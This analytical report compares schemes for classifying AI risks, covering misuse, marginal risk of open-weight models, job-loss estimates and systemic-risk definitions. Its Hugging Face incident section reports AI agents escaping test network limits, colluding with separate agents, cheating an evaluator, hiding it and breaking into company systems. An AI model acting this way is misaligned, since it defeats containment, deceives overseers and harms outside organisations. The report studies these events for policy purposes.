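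| Question | Answers and share of entries | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | about 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

"Other" covers risks that come from people and AI interacting, risks that span both periods, and descriptions too vague to classify. Many structural risks would fall into this category because neither a person nor a system is clearly the cause.

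These shares measure how people write about AI risk, not where harm comes from, because coders classified each risk as its original author had presented it. Coders would attribute "AI systems may discriminate" to AI and "developers may build discriminatory systems" to humans, although both sentences could describe the same event. Slattery and colleagues therefore put too much weight on the percentages when they suggest that regulators could use them to design their measures, with training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for risks that AI causes.

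#### Hazards and harms

The second taxonomy began as a list of six areas of risk from language models. The entries that fitted it worst concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance. After several revisions it had seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
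6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains, which the Delphi researchers used as fixed headings. One of them, "competitive dynamics", is listed under socioeconomic and environmental harm. A race between developers is mainly a cause of harm, but the causal taxonomy can only classify it as "other", so it ended up among the harms.

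The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 20. Only 3% of documents mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. Anyone writing a new scheme can use these gaps to look for risks that earlier schemes missed, although most authors may have left a risk out because they thought it unimportant.

The repository also excludes documents that are not in English or that cover only one sector or place, so a committee report on AI in banking would not have qualified. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. The researchers have not tested whether people outside the team would put the same risks under the same headings.

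### Three cases under each basis

Three invented cases show how much a risk's category depends on the basis for sorting. In the first, a criminal clones a woman's voice from an online video, phones her father and persuades him to send $20,000. In the second, a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. Its training data included too few people from one ethnic group, so the tool underestimates how ill patients from that group are, and five of them die. In the third, an insurer adopts AI to handle claims and lays off 10,000 staff.

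| Basis | Voice-cloning fraud | Biased triage tool | Mass layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Severity | Minor | Substantial | Severe |
| Time horizon | Present | Present | Present or near-term |
| Sector | Finance | Health | Finance |
| Right or interest | Privacy or property | Equality and effective remedy | No clear heading |
| Stage | Deployment and usage | Design, training and testing | Longer-term diffusion |

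Sorting by cause separates the three cases neatly, but not all of them fit in the Safety Report. The 2026 edition dropped bias from its scope and covers only general-purpose AI, so a triage tool built for a single task is excluded for both reasons. The layoffs don't fit easily either, because one insurer's decision becomes part of a systemic risk only when many employers do the same.

The severity ratings come from the Delphi study's scales for physical harm and financial loss. If each of the 10,000 workers loses $50,000 in wages, the layoffs cost $500 million in total, which counts as "severe", a higher rating than five deaths receive. The rating also depends on whether incidents are counted separately or together. One fraud of $20,000 is "minor", but 10,000 of them would cost $200 million and also be "severe".

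Sorting risks by time puts the fraud and the triage tool in the same category. Narayan told Parliament that criminals were already using deepfakes to take people's money. Biased tools are also a present problem. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI used to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Job losses are harder to date. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The harm may already have reached a young copywriter but still be a future risk for an insurance clerk.

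Sorting by sector puts the layoffs next to the fraud, because banks and insurers both belong to finance. If the hospital had laid off its administrators, those layoffs would go next to the triage tool. A report arranged by sector would split economy-wide layoffs among all its chapters, and readers might never see the total.

Sorting by rights produces the most awkward results. The fraud involves both privacy and property, because the fraudster used the woman's voice to take her father's money. The triage tool breaches the right to equality, and may also deny patients an effective remedy if they never learn that the hospital used it. The layoffs may breach no right if the insurer followed employment law, but if most of the people it dismissed were women, the case could fall under equality, as the triage tool does.

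Sorting by stage separates all three cases, but it oversimplifies them. The triage tool fits both the design stage and the usage stage, because its developer trained it on poor data and the hospital used it without checking how it performed for different groups.

The repository's causal taxonomy can group the fraud with the layoffs because it defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The fraudster expects to take money, and the insurer expects to dismiss staff. If the original documents had described the cases that way, both would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment. The layoffs are not misuse in any ordinary sense, and the repository's second taxonomy separates the two cases, putting the fraud under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and the layoffs under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality".

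### What makes a scheme good

A good scheme should be complete, so that every relevant risk has a heading. Its headings shouldn't overlap, so that two people put the same risk in the same place. It should also help a government decide who is responsible for acting. Slattery and colleagues observed that many schemes cover a wide range of risks by letting risks span several categories, while others stay short and leave risks out.

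Researchers can test whether a set of categories is complete by having someone label risks without seeing it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI risks in companies' annual reports, tested a ten-category scheme this way by asking an AI model to invent its own labels for 100 passages. The model classified 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, and none suggested a missing category. Four of the ten categories, including national security and environmental impact, didn't appear as themes, so the test couldn't show whether those four were useful. It also couldn't detect risks that companies had missed or chosen not to disclose.

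Overlap is harder to measure. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, scored how similar the wording of its 15 categories was, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.01. On a similar measure of meaning, the average was 0.24. But these scores compare definitions, and a real case can fit two categories even when their definitions don't overlap. The cloned voice, for example, is both fraud and a breach of privacy, though those categories have hardly any words in common.

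The most important test for an official report is whether its categories show who is responsible, and the cause-based scheme does badly on this in the triage case. "Malfunction" describes what went wrong but leaves open whether the developer or the hospital should have prevented it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and wanted to hold responsible whoever can best prevent the harm. A scheme based on stages helps because it separates the developer's training data from the hospital's checks.

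*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) makes the broader criticism that people choose which risks to name, and that those who treat AI risk as a technical problem put technical fixes ahead of accountability and remedy. This is plausible for the triage tool, since "malfunction" suggests retraining the model and "right to an effective remedy" suggests compensating the families. But people also choose which rights to list, and a list of rights works less well for the layoffs.

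#### Does overlap make a scheme arbitrary?

If a harm fits under several headings, where it goes depends on who classifies it. A critic could conclude that the headings are arbitrary and that any ranking or count based on them is too.

The usual defense of overlapping categories is that a category scheme works like a book's index, where a page can appear under several entries. Slattery and colleagues take this view of their seven domains, and give AI-generated disinformation as an example that belongs under both misinformation and misuse. This defense holds for schemes that only help people find things. Avoiding overlap also has little value by itself. Sorting risks by their first letter would give every risk exactly one place, but readers would learn nothing from it.

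But an index is a bad basis for counting. The repository's coders had to put each entry in its single most relevant subdomain, so the number of entries under misinformation depends partly on how one coder settled the close cases. Janjeva and colleagues avoided this problem because they didn't use their framework to measure or compare risks. The Delphi researchers did compare them, so overlapping headings mattered much more in their study.

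Overlap also causes trouble when a government assigns work to regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. If the triage tool appears under both health and equality, each regulator may assume that the other is handling it. A report can keep both headings if it also recommends which regulator should act first.

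## Misuse and its boundary with malfunction

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal clones a stranger's voice to trick her father. If a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, but he trusted the chatbot and meant no harm, the incident falls under malfunction.

Bengio and colleagues define misuse in almost the same way in the International AI Safety Report, as cases where actors "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". But their section on manipulation, which they place under malicious use, also covers companion apps, which can make people psychologically dependent when developers design them to hold users' attention. These developers want engagement and may not intend any harm, so such cases don't strictly fit the definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these harms can be unintentional and that their categories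 overlap. They probably kept deliberate and unintentional manipulation together because the same research on persuasion applies to both.

### Does careless use count?

Lawyers distinguish intention from recklessness, which means seeing an unjustified risk and taking it anyway, and from negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Reports on AI often leave it unclear which of these count as misuse. Suppose a hospital manager knows that a chatbot has failed its safety checks but lets it diagnose patients to save money. The manager is reckless but doesn't want anyone to die, so this isn't misuse as Bengio and colleagues define it. It would be misuse in the broader sense that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in 2019, which covered any unethical use. The Lords committee avoided the problem by listing inappropriate deployment separately from malicious people gaining new tools. Rough's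 summary for the Commons Library gives only cybercrime and weapons as examples of misuse, so it is unclear where the hospital case would fit.

Some cases are hard to classify even when the user acts deliberately. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about AI that scans people's faces in public without their consent. The people who run these systems use them this way on purpose, but whether they intend harm depends on whether the intrusion itself is a harm.

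The narrow definition of misuse, which requires intent to harm, is more useful for sorting risks. In almost any accident, somebody could have been more careful, so a misuse category that covered carelessness would also include most malfunctions.

### Marginal risk

Criminals committed fraud and spread propaganda long before they had AI. Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

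marginal risk = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals would commit 1,000 frauds a year with existing tools and 1,200 after a new model comes out. The marginal risk is 200 frauds a year, even if the criminals use the model for all 1,200. A witness who counts every crime involving AI will therefore overstate how much crime AI has added.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied this idea in July 2024 to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An executive order had asked for a report on their risks and benefits, and NTIA drew on 332 replies to a public consultation to write its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that NTIA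 assessed the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI. A danger that open and closed models pose equally would therefore not count against open ones. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of open-weight models.

This conclusion depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult", so the agency preferred to gather more evidence. An agency that thought irreversible releases needed justification in advance could have used the same uncertainty to argue for restrictions. NTIA left restrictions open as a possibility, and its recommendations, which appear in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, included tracking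 how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones.

According to Bengio and colleagues, open-weight models were less than a year behind closed models on prominent benchmarks by February 2026. They also found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Users can remove such safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, and the developer can't recall an open-weight model after release. If both findings are right, only about a year may pass between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and an open one that is much harder to police.

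Some newer evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI deliberately retrained its 2025 open-weight models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against this kind of retraining ten times better than defences added later.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps. It was particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Official concern has therefore grown since 2024, but mainly because of what the models can do and how quickly they spread. Bengio and colleagues still describe estimating the marginal risk as complex.

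### How the baseline changes a claim

The same evidence can look alarming or unremarkable depending on the baseline a witness chooses to compare AI with. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its message by 21.2 percentage points. A witness who gave MPs only that number would be telling the truth but leaving out that real covert propaganda written by people raised agreement by 23 points, which made the AI's text slightly less persuasive than what propagandists already had.

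AI could still add to the risk by making propaganda cheaper. Lyric Jain gave the Lords committee an estimate of how cheap such material had become, using a 2016 Russian campaign as the baseline. The estimate is good evidence that content has become cheaper, but it doesn't show that campaigns now do more damage. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

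A claim about open-weight models needs an even more careful comparison. Suppose a witness testifies that one of these models gave a novice useful advice about making a biological weapon. What else the witness must show depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What the witness must also show |
|---|---|
| No help of any kind | Nothing more |
| Web searches and textbooks | Novices do better with the model than with these |
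| Closed models | Closed models would refuse, or their developers would notice |
| Earlier open-weight models | The earlier models couldn't help as much |

The last baseline is the most favourable to a developer, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the total risk is 63% higher. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. Comparing every model with the risk in a fixed year would show the full increase, but it would also count earlier developers' risks against the newest one.

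### The Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises incidents that occurred during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July 2026. AI agents got past network restrictions and communicated with agents that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal this, and broke into parts of two companies' systems. People set the agents' tasks but did not direct each step.

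If a criminal had ordered the agents to do this, it would have been misuse, and Hugging Face might have seen the same intrusion. The category therefore depends on whether someone intended the harm, which the victim can't observe. Here nobody did, and the incident was a malfunction because the agents behaved in ways their operators didn't intend.

But "malfunction" is an odd word for agents that were pursuing their assigned task rather capably. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the system "didn't fail at all". They think agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules will naturally take harmful shortcuts.

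OpenAI both developed and used these agents. If it was careless, then whether the incident was misuse or malfunction depends on whether carelessness counts as misuse, as with the hospital manager's chatbot.

#### How officials classified it

Officials mostly described the incident as a failure to contain or control the agents. In a letter to the AI minister on 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah wrote that the agents had "escaped the test limits". She asked about incident reporting, containment and whether developers' safety tests were robust enough.

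Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents in several incidents that summer had gone beyond what their operators intended. He blamed inadequate controls and said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. In some cases, the test environment was misconfigured or the task was impossible to complete as instructed. One incident occurred at the government's AI Security Institute rather than at a company.

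The main classification from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. However, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations. The panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise has headings for both misalignment and safeguard coverage.

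These explanations are compatible. The agents got out because containment was weak, and their training may be why they tried. Better containment would probably have prevented this incident, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were inclined to do.

Rough avoided the choice by describing the incident in her section on governance, next to the government's response, instead of among the risks.

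Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report requires that nobody controls the system and that there is no clear way to regain control. People stopped these agents, so the incident doesn't meet that definition. The UN panel's definition requires only that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident arguably met that definition for a time, although the panel calls it a warning of one possible route to loss of control. The definitions differ even though Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the panel.

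### Causes and means in one list

In paragraph 4 of *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks and other harms". This list mixes causes with means. Misuse and loss of control are causes of harm, while a cyber-attack is a means that either can involve. The harm is the result, such as stolen records or cancelled operations at a hospital.

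Separating the means from the intention makes the overlap easier to see:

| Means | Someone intends the harm | Nobody intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | A criminal uses AI to break into a company | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Persuasion | A fraudster uses a cloned voice to obtain money | An agent in a test tries to get people to do something its operators never intended |

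Narayan reported cases of the last kind. The committee's list has no separate item for persuasion, so a voice-cloning fraud appears only under misuse, while a criminal's break-in appears under both misuse and cyber-attacks. This overlap doesn't matter much in a general warning, but it would distort a count of incidents or a budget divided by item.

The paragraph also uses "control" in two senses. It describes open-weight models as difficult to control once released, meaning that their developers can't recall them or monitor their use. Loss of control normally means that a system acts outside human direction. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer may have complete control over it, although its developer has none.

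### Who is responsible for misuse?

Critics object that the misuse heading shifts responsibility from developers to users. If a malicious user caused the harm, the obvious remedy is to punish that user, and the developer can present itself as uninvolved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint about developers who pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, because deployers often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks.

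Fake sexual images show why the objection has some force. The person who makes such an image of a classmate is responsible for it, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which the vast majority of "nudify" apps explicitly targeted women, so the makers of those apps should have expected this use. Much earlier, developers of image models can make these images harder to produce by filtering sexual content out of the training data.

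Calling an incident a malfunction can also divert attention from the developer. Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel shifted blame from OpenAI to the model by presenting corporate misconduct as misalignment. They want governments to rely more on corporate liability, which they think justifies action without settling disputes about catastrophic risk. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a similar view among industry critics, who attributed many of the summer's incidents to companies' security lapses.

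Tucker and colleagues are partly unfair to the panel. They quote its explanation that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The panel also discussed civil liability, but thought it would be hard to establish causation, decide what counts as reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm to pay. Liability may give a company a reason to fix its agents, but engineers still have to work out how. If harmful shortcuts were as predictable as Tucker and colleagues claim, however, that would strengthen the case that OpenAI was negligent.

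The main reply to the objection is that intent matters in criminal law. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. A criminal who directs an AI agent to break into a company could meet that test. If the Hugging Face incident had come under the Act, prosecutors would probably have struggled to find anyone who met it, because no human chose the steps. A government that wants to prevent both kinds of break-in needs something besides a criminal offence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed both criminalising misuse and placing a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, so keeping the heading doesn't have to excuse developers from responsibility.

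Knowing whether harm was intended also helps officials choose safeguards. A developer can watch for suspicious requests and close a malicious user's account, but this would not have helped with OpenAI's agents, which had no malicious user. Unlike an ordinary software fault, someone who wants to cause harm will look for ways around a filter, for instance by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

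This part of the reply is weaker for AI agents, because they can search for gaps too. The UN panel questioned whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. Developers may therefore need to protect against their own agents much as they do against intruders, even when nobody has asked the agents to do anything wrong.

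## Economic disruption and the two meanings of systemic risk

When a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, people lose their jobs even though nobody has misused the AI and it works as intended. Such harms usually fall under economic disruption, which covers job loss, lower job quality, inequality and market concentration.

Several of these problems can occur at once. In July 2026 Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of UK unions, told the Business and Trade Committee that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant, partly because customers were using AI chatbots. The staff who stayed were getting the angriest customers and the hardest problems, and he said their employer wouldn't discuss whether their pay should reflect this. Dividends had risen by 33% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, although he accepted that much of the profit came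 from energy prices. A count of lost jobs would include the 500 redundancies but not the harder work or how the gains were shared. Market concentration would also become a concern if British Gas and its competitors all had to buy their chatbots from the same two or three developers.

### Where reports put economic disruption

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee split its discussion of economic disruption across several chapters of its 2024 report on language models. It covered jobs in the chapter on innovation strategy, under the heading "Benefitting workers", market concentration in a chapter on open and closed models, and writers' and artists' lost income in one on copyright. In the risk chapter, it mentioned "economic displacement" once, in a list of social problems that language models may amplify, before turning to bias and data protection.

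The committee concluded that imminent and widespread unemployment was "not plausible", though some people would inevitably lose out. In a footnote, it cited a report by the bank Goldman Sachs and written submissions from the Market Research Society, the Creators Rights Alliance and a University of Surrey institute. These four sources are rather thin support for a forecast about the whole labour market, and the committee cited nine for its claim about malicious uses.

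The placement also affected what readers noticed. None of the ten headline recommendations in the report's summary mentions job losses, though one calls for more support for skills. *Building*, a construction magazine, covered the report under the headline *Lords report downplays new tech’s potential to disrupt labour market*. The magazine wrote in its opening sentence that AI "will not cause widespread unemployment", omitting the word "imminent".

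In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues treat labour market impacts as one of two systemic risks. They discuss inequality in the same section, because AI may shift income from workers to company owners and from poorer countries to richer ones. Market concentration had its own section in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 one.

The Commons examined the workforce in a separate inquiry, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*. The committee expected AI to "cost jobs, and create jobs", so the inquiry treated employment as both a risk and an opportunity from the start. But jobs were not the main subject of the first hearing, in April 2026, which the committee advertised with the question of where the UK stood in the global race to develop frontier AI. On the first panel, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said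 that AI was moving more slowly than companies claimed, "even on jobs, which I am sure we will come to", but according to the committee's transcript, the panel ended without returning to the subject.

Employers and unions gave evidence in June, and labour specialists in July. By early November the committee had published no report from the inquiry. Later that month, by then called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it published *Guardrails for growth*. *Guardrails for growth* cites the April workforce hearing to support the idea that Britain could export AI testing services. It also cites a government assessment of AI's impact on the labour market, but for a productivity figure.

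Reports can also classify job quality as a rights issue. The Joint Committee on Human Rights did this with AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

Ministers also tend to describe AI's effect on jobs as an opportunity. In August 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to reduce the risk of AI displacing workers. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), opened with AI's "potentially transformative benefits" and listed training schemes and a new AI Economics Institute. A later answer, UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), put the institute's extra funding at £23 million and gave its subjects as productivity, growth, employment and living standards. The government studies job losses in this institute and tests models for dangerous abilities in another, the AI Security Institute. This division is sensible because the two tasks need different skills,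 but somebody still has to compare the institutes' findings.

### What economic witnesses measure

A technical witness can test whether a system writes working software. An economic witness who wants to know what this does to programmers also needs to know what the system costs, how many employers will use it, and whether cheaper software makes people want more of it. Four common measures each answer only part of this:

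| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Jobs with tasks that AI could do or help with | About 60% of jobs in advanced economies |
| Adoption | People or firms using AI | 46% of US workers by mid-2025 |
| Employers' plans | Employers who expect AI to reduce their workforce | 17% of UK employers in late 2025 |
| Net employment | Jobs gained minus jobs lost | No clear overall effect in Denmark or the US |

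The figure for employers' plans comes from a survey by a professional body for personnel managers, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025). The other three come from studies cited by Bengio and colleagues. The four figures are compatible. Most jobs could be exposed while total employment stays the same, and the survey counts an employer who expects to cut one post the same as one who expects to cut a thousand.

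An average can also hide large changes for particular groups. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which monthly earnings for writers on one freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. In the US occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell for younger workers but held steady or rose for older ones. The Lords warned in 2024 that automating junior tasks could make it harder to get a first job, and this has held up well. Their main remedy, retraining, has less support because studies of it have had mixed results.

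Evidence from employers has a different weakness. Stephen Phipson, chief executive of the manufacturers' group Make UK, told MPs in June that firms adopting AI became about 20% more productive and took on more staff. Employment Hero, which sells software to employers, reported this as good news for jobs. Phipson may be right about those firms, but growing firms may also be more likely to buy AI. If adopters win orders from competitors, those competitors may cut staff, and a survey of adopters would not count those losses.

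Economic testimony is also hard to combine with technical testimony because it depends on technical assumptions. According to Bengio and colleagues, many disagreements among economists stem from different views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. That is partly a question for engineers, so a committee that hears two economists disagree about unemployment should ask what each assumes AI will be able to do. If their assumptions differ, the committee would learn very little from averaging their forecasts.

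### How "30% of tasks exposed" becomes a number of jobs

Suppose an occupation has one million workers, and AI could do tasks that take up 30% of each worker's time. One simple way to estimate how many jobs remain is:

jobs remaining = workers × (1 − exposed share × share of employers adopting × share of exposed work AI takes over) × change in demand

The same 30% then gives very different results:

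| Assumption | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|
| AI takes over all the exposed work at every employer, and demand stays the same | 300,000 lost |
| Half of employers adopt AI, which takes over half of the exposed work there | 75,000 lost |
| As above, but cheaper output raises demand by 10% | 17,500 gained |
| A job disappears only if AI can do at least half of its tasks | None lost |
| All employers adopt AI and redesign the work, so half of the remaining tasks become unnecessary too | 650,000 lost |

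The first three rows use the formula. The fourth row resembles a rule in a Goldman Sachs chart that the Lords reproduced. That rule labels a job "likely replacement" when AI could do at least half of its tasks, and "AI complement" when AI could do between 10% and 49% of them.

The last row follows a point that Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, made to the Business and Trade Committee in July. A study may find that machines could do 75% of a job but not the other 25%. Frey said the question is whether anyone needs that 25%, because factories replaced craftsmen by reorganising the work so that many of their movements were no longer necessary, rather than by copying each one. Job losses could therefore exceed the exposed share.

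Frey has seen people misread such figures. In 2013 he and Michael Osborne, who testified to MPs ten years later, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Many people repeated this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear, although the estimate was of what machines might become able to do.

Demand can have a particularly large effect on how many jobs are lost. In 2025 a JPMorgan Chase executive expected the bank's operations staff to shrink by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Each employee would then handle about 39% more work. If the business didn't grow at all, the same gain in productivity would let the bank cut about 28% of those staff.

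### The Senate report that asked ChatGPT

The JPMorgan forecast appears in the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). The report's subtitle includes a much larger number, the nearly 100 million US jobs that AI and automation could destroy in a decade. Minority staff wrote the report for Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, and the full committee didn't adopt it.

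Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called it a "ChatGPT-based analysis", which is accurate. The staff produced the figure as follows:

1. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a US government database.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to place each task on a four-level scale for the next ten years, from impossible to automate to fully automatable.
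3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied this percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The total was 97 million people, or about 60% of everyone then working in the US. It included 89% of fast food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses.

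The fourth step turns a judgement about tasks into a number of lost jobs, but the staff didn't publish the formula. Their description of the method leaves out the cost of the technology, changes in demand, new jobs and customers' preferences. Frey gave an example of such preferences when he told MPs he was happy to use a self-service checkout but didn't want to have dinner with his wife "in a giant vending machine".

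The second step is also weak. GPT-4.1 had no data about the next ten years, so its ratings are opinions. The staff adapted a study by OpenAI researchers and others that had compared GPT-4's ratings with people's ratings, but the staff did not report making a similar comparison. That study measured exposure and did not predict whether AI would help workers or replace them.

The staff also treated exposure as loss when they wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The bank had written that AI could *expose* the equivalent of that many jobs to automation. The Lords committee cited the same Goldman Sachs article in a report that was reassuring rather than alarming. It used the article's estimate that AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy, and it cited the research behind the article to support its view that widespread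 unemployment wasn't imminent.

In the report's defence, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff were open about the uncertainty. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and described the result as one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. Senator Bernie Sanders was less cautious. His office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* put the figure in its headline without mentioning ChatGPT there. In remarks reproduced in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025), Sanders called the number a finding of the report and added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate."

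He could be right, because companies that redesign whole jobs might cut more of them than a list of tasks suggests. But the method can't show whether 97 million is too low or far too high. The figure is best read as one model's estimate of how much American work machines could do by 2035.

The company documents the staff collected are more useful evidence, because executives know their own plans. Amazon's chief executive told employees he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. But the staff listed such statements beside past layoffs without showing that AI had caused the layoffs. Walmart's 70,000 job cuts, for example, were spread over five years, and some came before ChatGPT existed.

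A shortened quotation also made one company's plans sound more drastic. In their summary, the staff wrote that the health insurer UnitedHealth expected AI to "direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, in a table later in the report, continues "to the best resource". The insurer was describing AI that routes calls, a much smaller change than AI that answers them.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

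The Safety Report and EU law both use the term "systemic risk", but neither list of named risks shares an item with the other:

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU AI Act and 2025 Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Wide use of AI across society | The abilities of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Named risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
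| Job loss | Included | Not on the list |
| Legal duties | None | Developers must assess and reduce the risks |

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

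The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Every developer that signs the relevant chapter must assess the Code's four "specified systemic risks", which are listed in the table.

Bengio and colleagues put most of those risks under malicious use or malfunctions instead. Yoshua Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code, so the difference can't be explained by a lack of contact between two separate groups of experts.

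A reader can easily confuse the two meanings. If an AI company announces that it has assessed all the specified systemic risks of its new model, someone who knows the term from the Safety Report might think the company had studied the model's effect on employment, when it may only have tested for weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. An official might also read that job loss is a systemic risk and conclude that EU law already requires developers to prevent it.

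Readers can often tell which meaning of "systemic risk" is intended from the surrounding words. EU documents refer to a "model with systemic risk", so the risk belongs to a particular model. In the Safety Report, the risk comes from many people and organisations using AI, and it may not be traceable to any single model.

The EU definition could cover some job loss. The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four, and its examples include risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. Sudden mass unemployment caused by one very capable model could plausibly qualify as harm to society as a whole. Gradual layoffs would be much harder to fit, because they would result from thousands of employers making their own decisions with different companies' models.

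The EU had a practical reason to leave jobs off the list. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, but a model that refused work people used to be paid for would be useless to most customers. Taxes, benefits and employment law, which governments control, are better tools for dealing with job losses.

The Act covers some aspects of job quality under a different term, "high-risk", which it applies to AI systems that employers use to select applicants, allocate tasks, monitor staff or decide on dismissals. An employer who uses AI to choose which workers to dismiss could therefore have duties under the high-risk rules, while one who dismisses the same workers because a chatbot now does their jobs might have none.

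## Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above some very high threshold. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild and prepare better for the next one.

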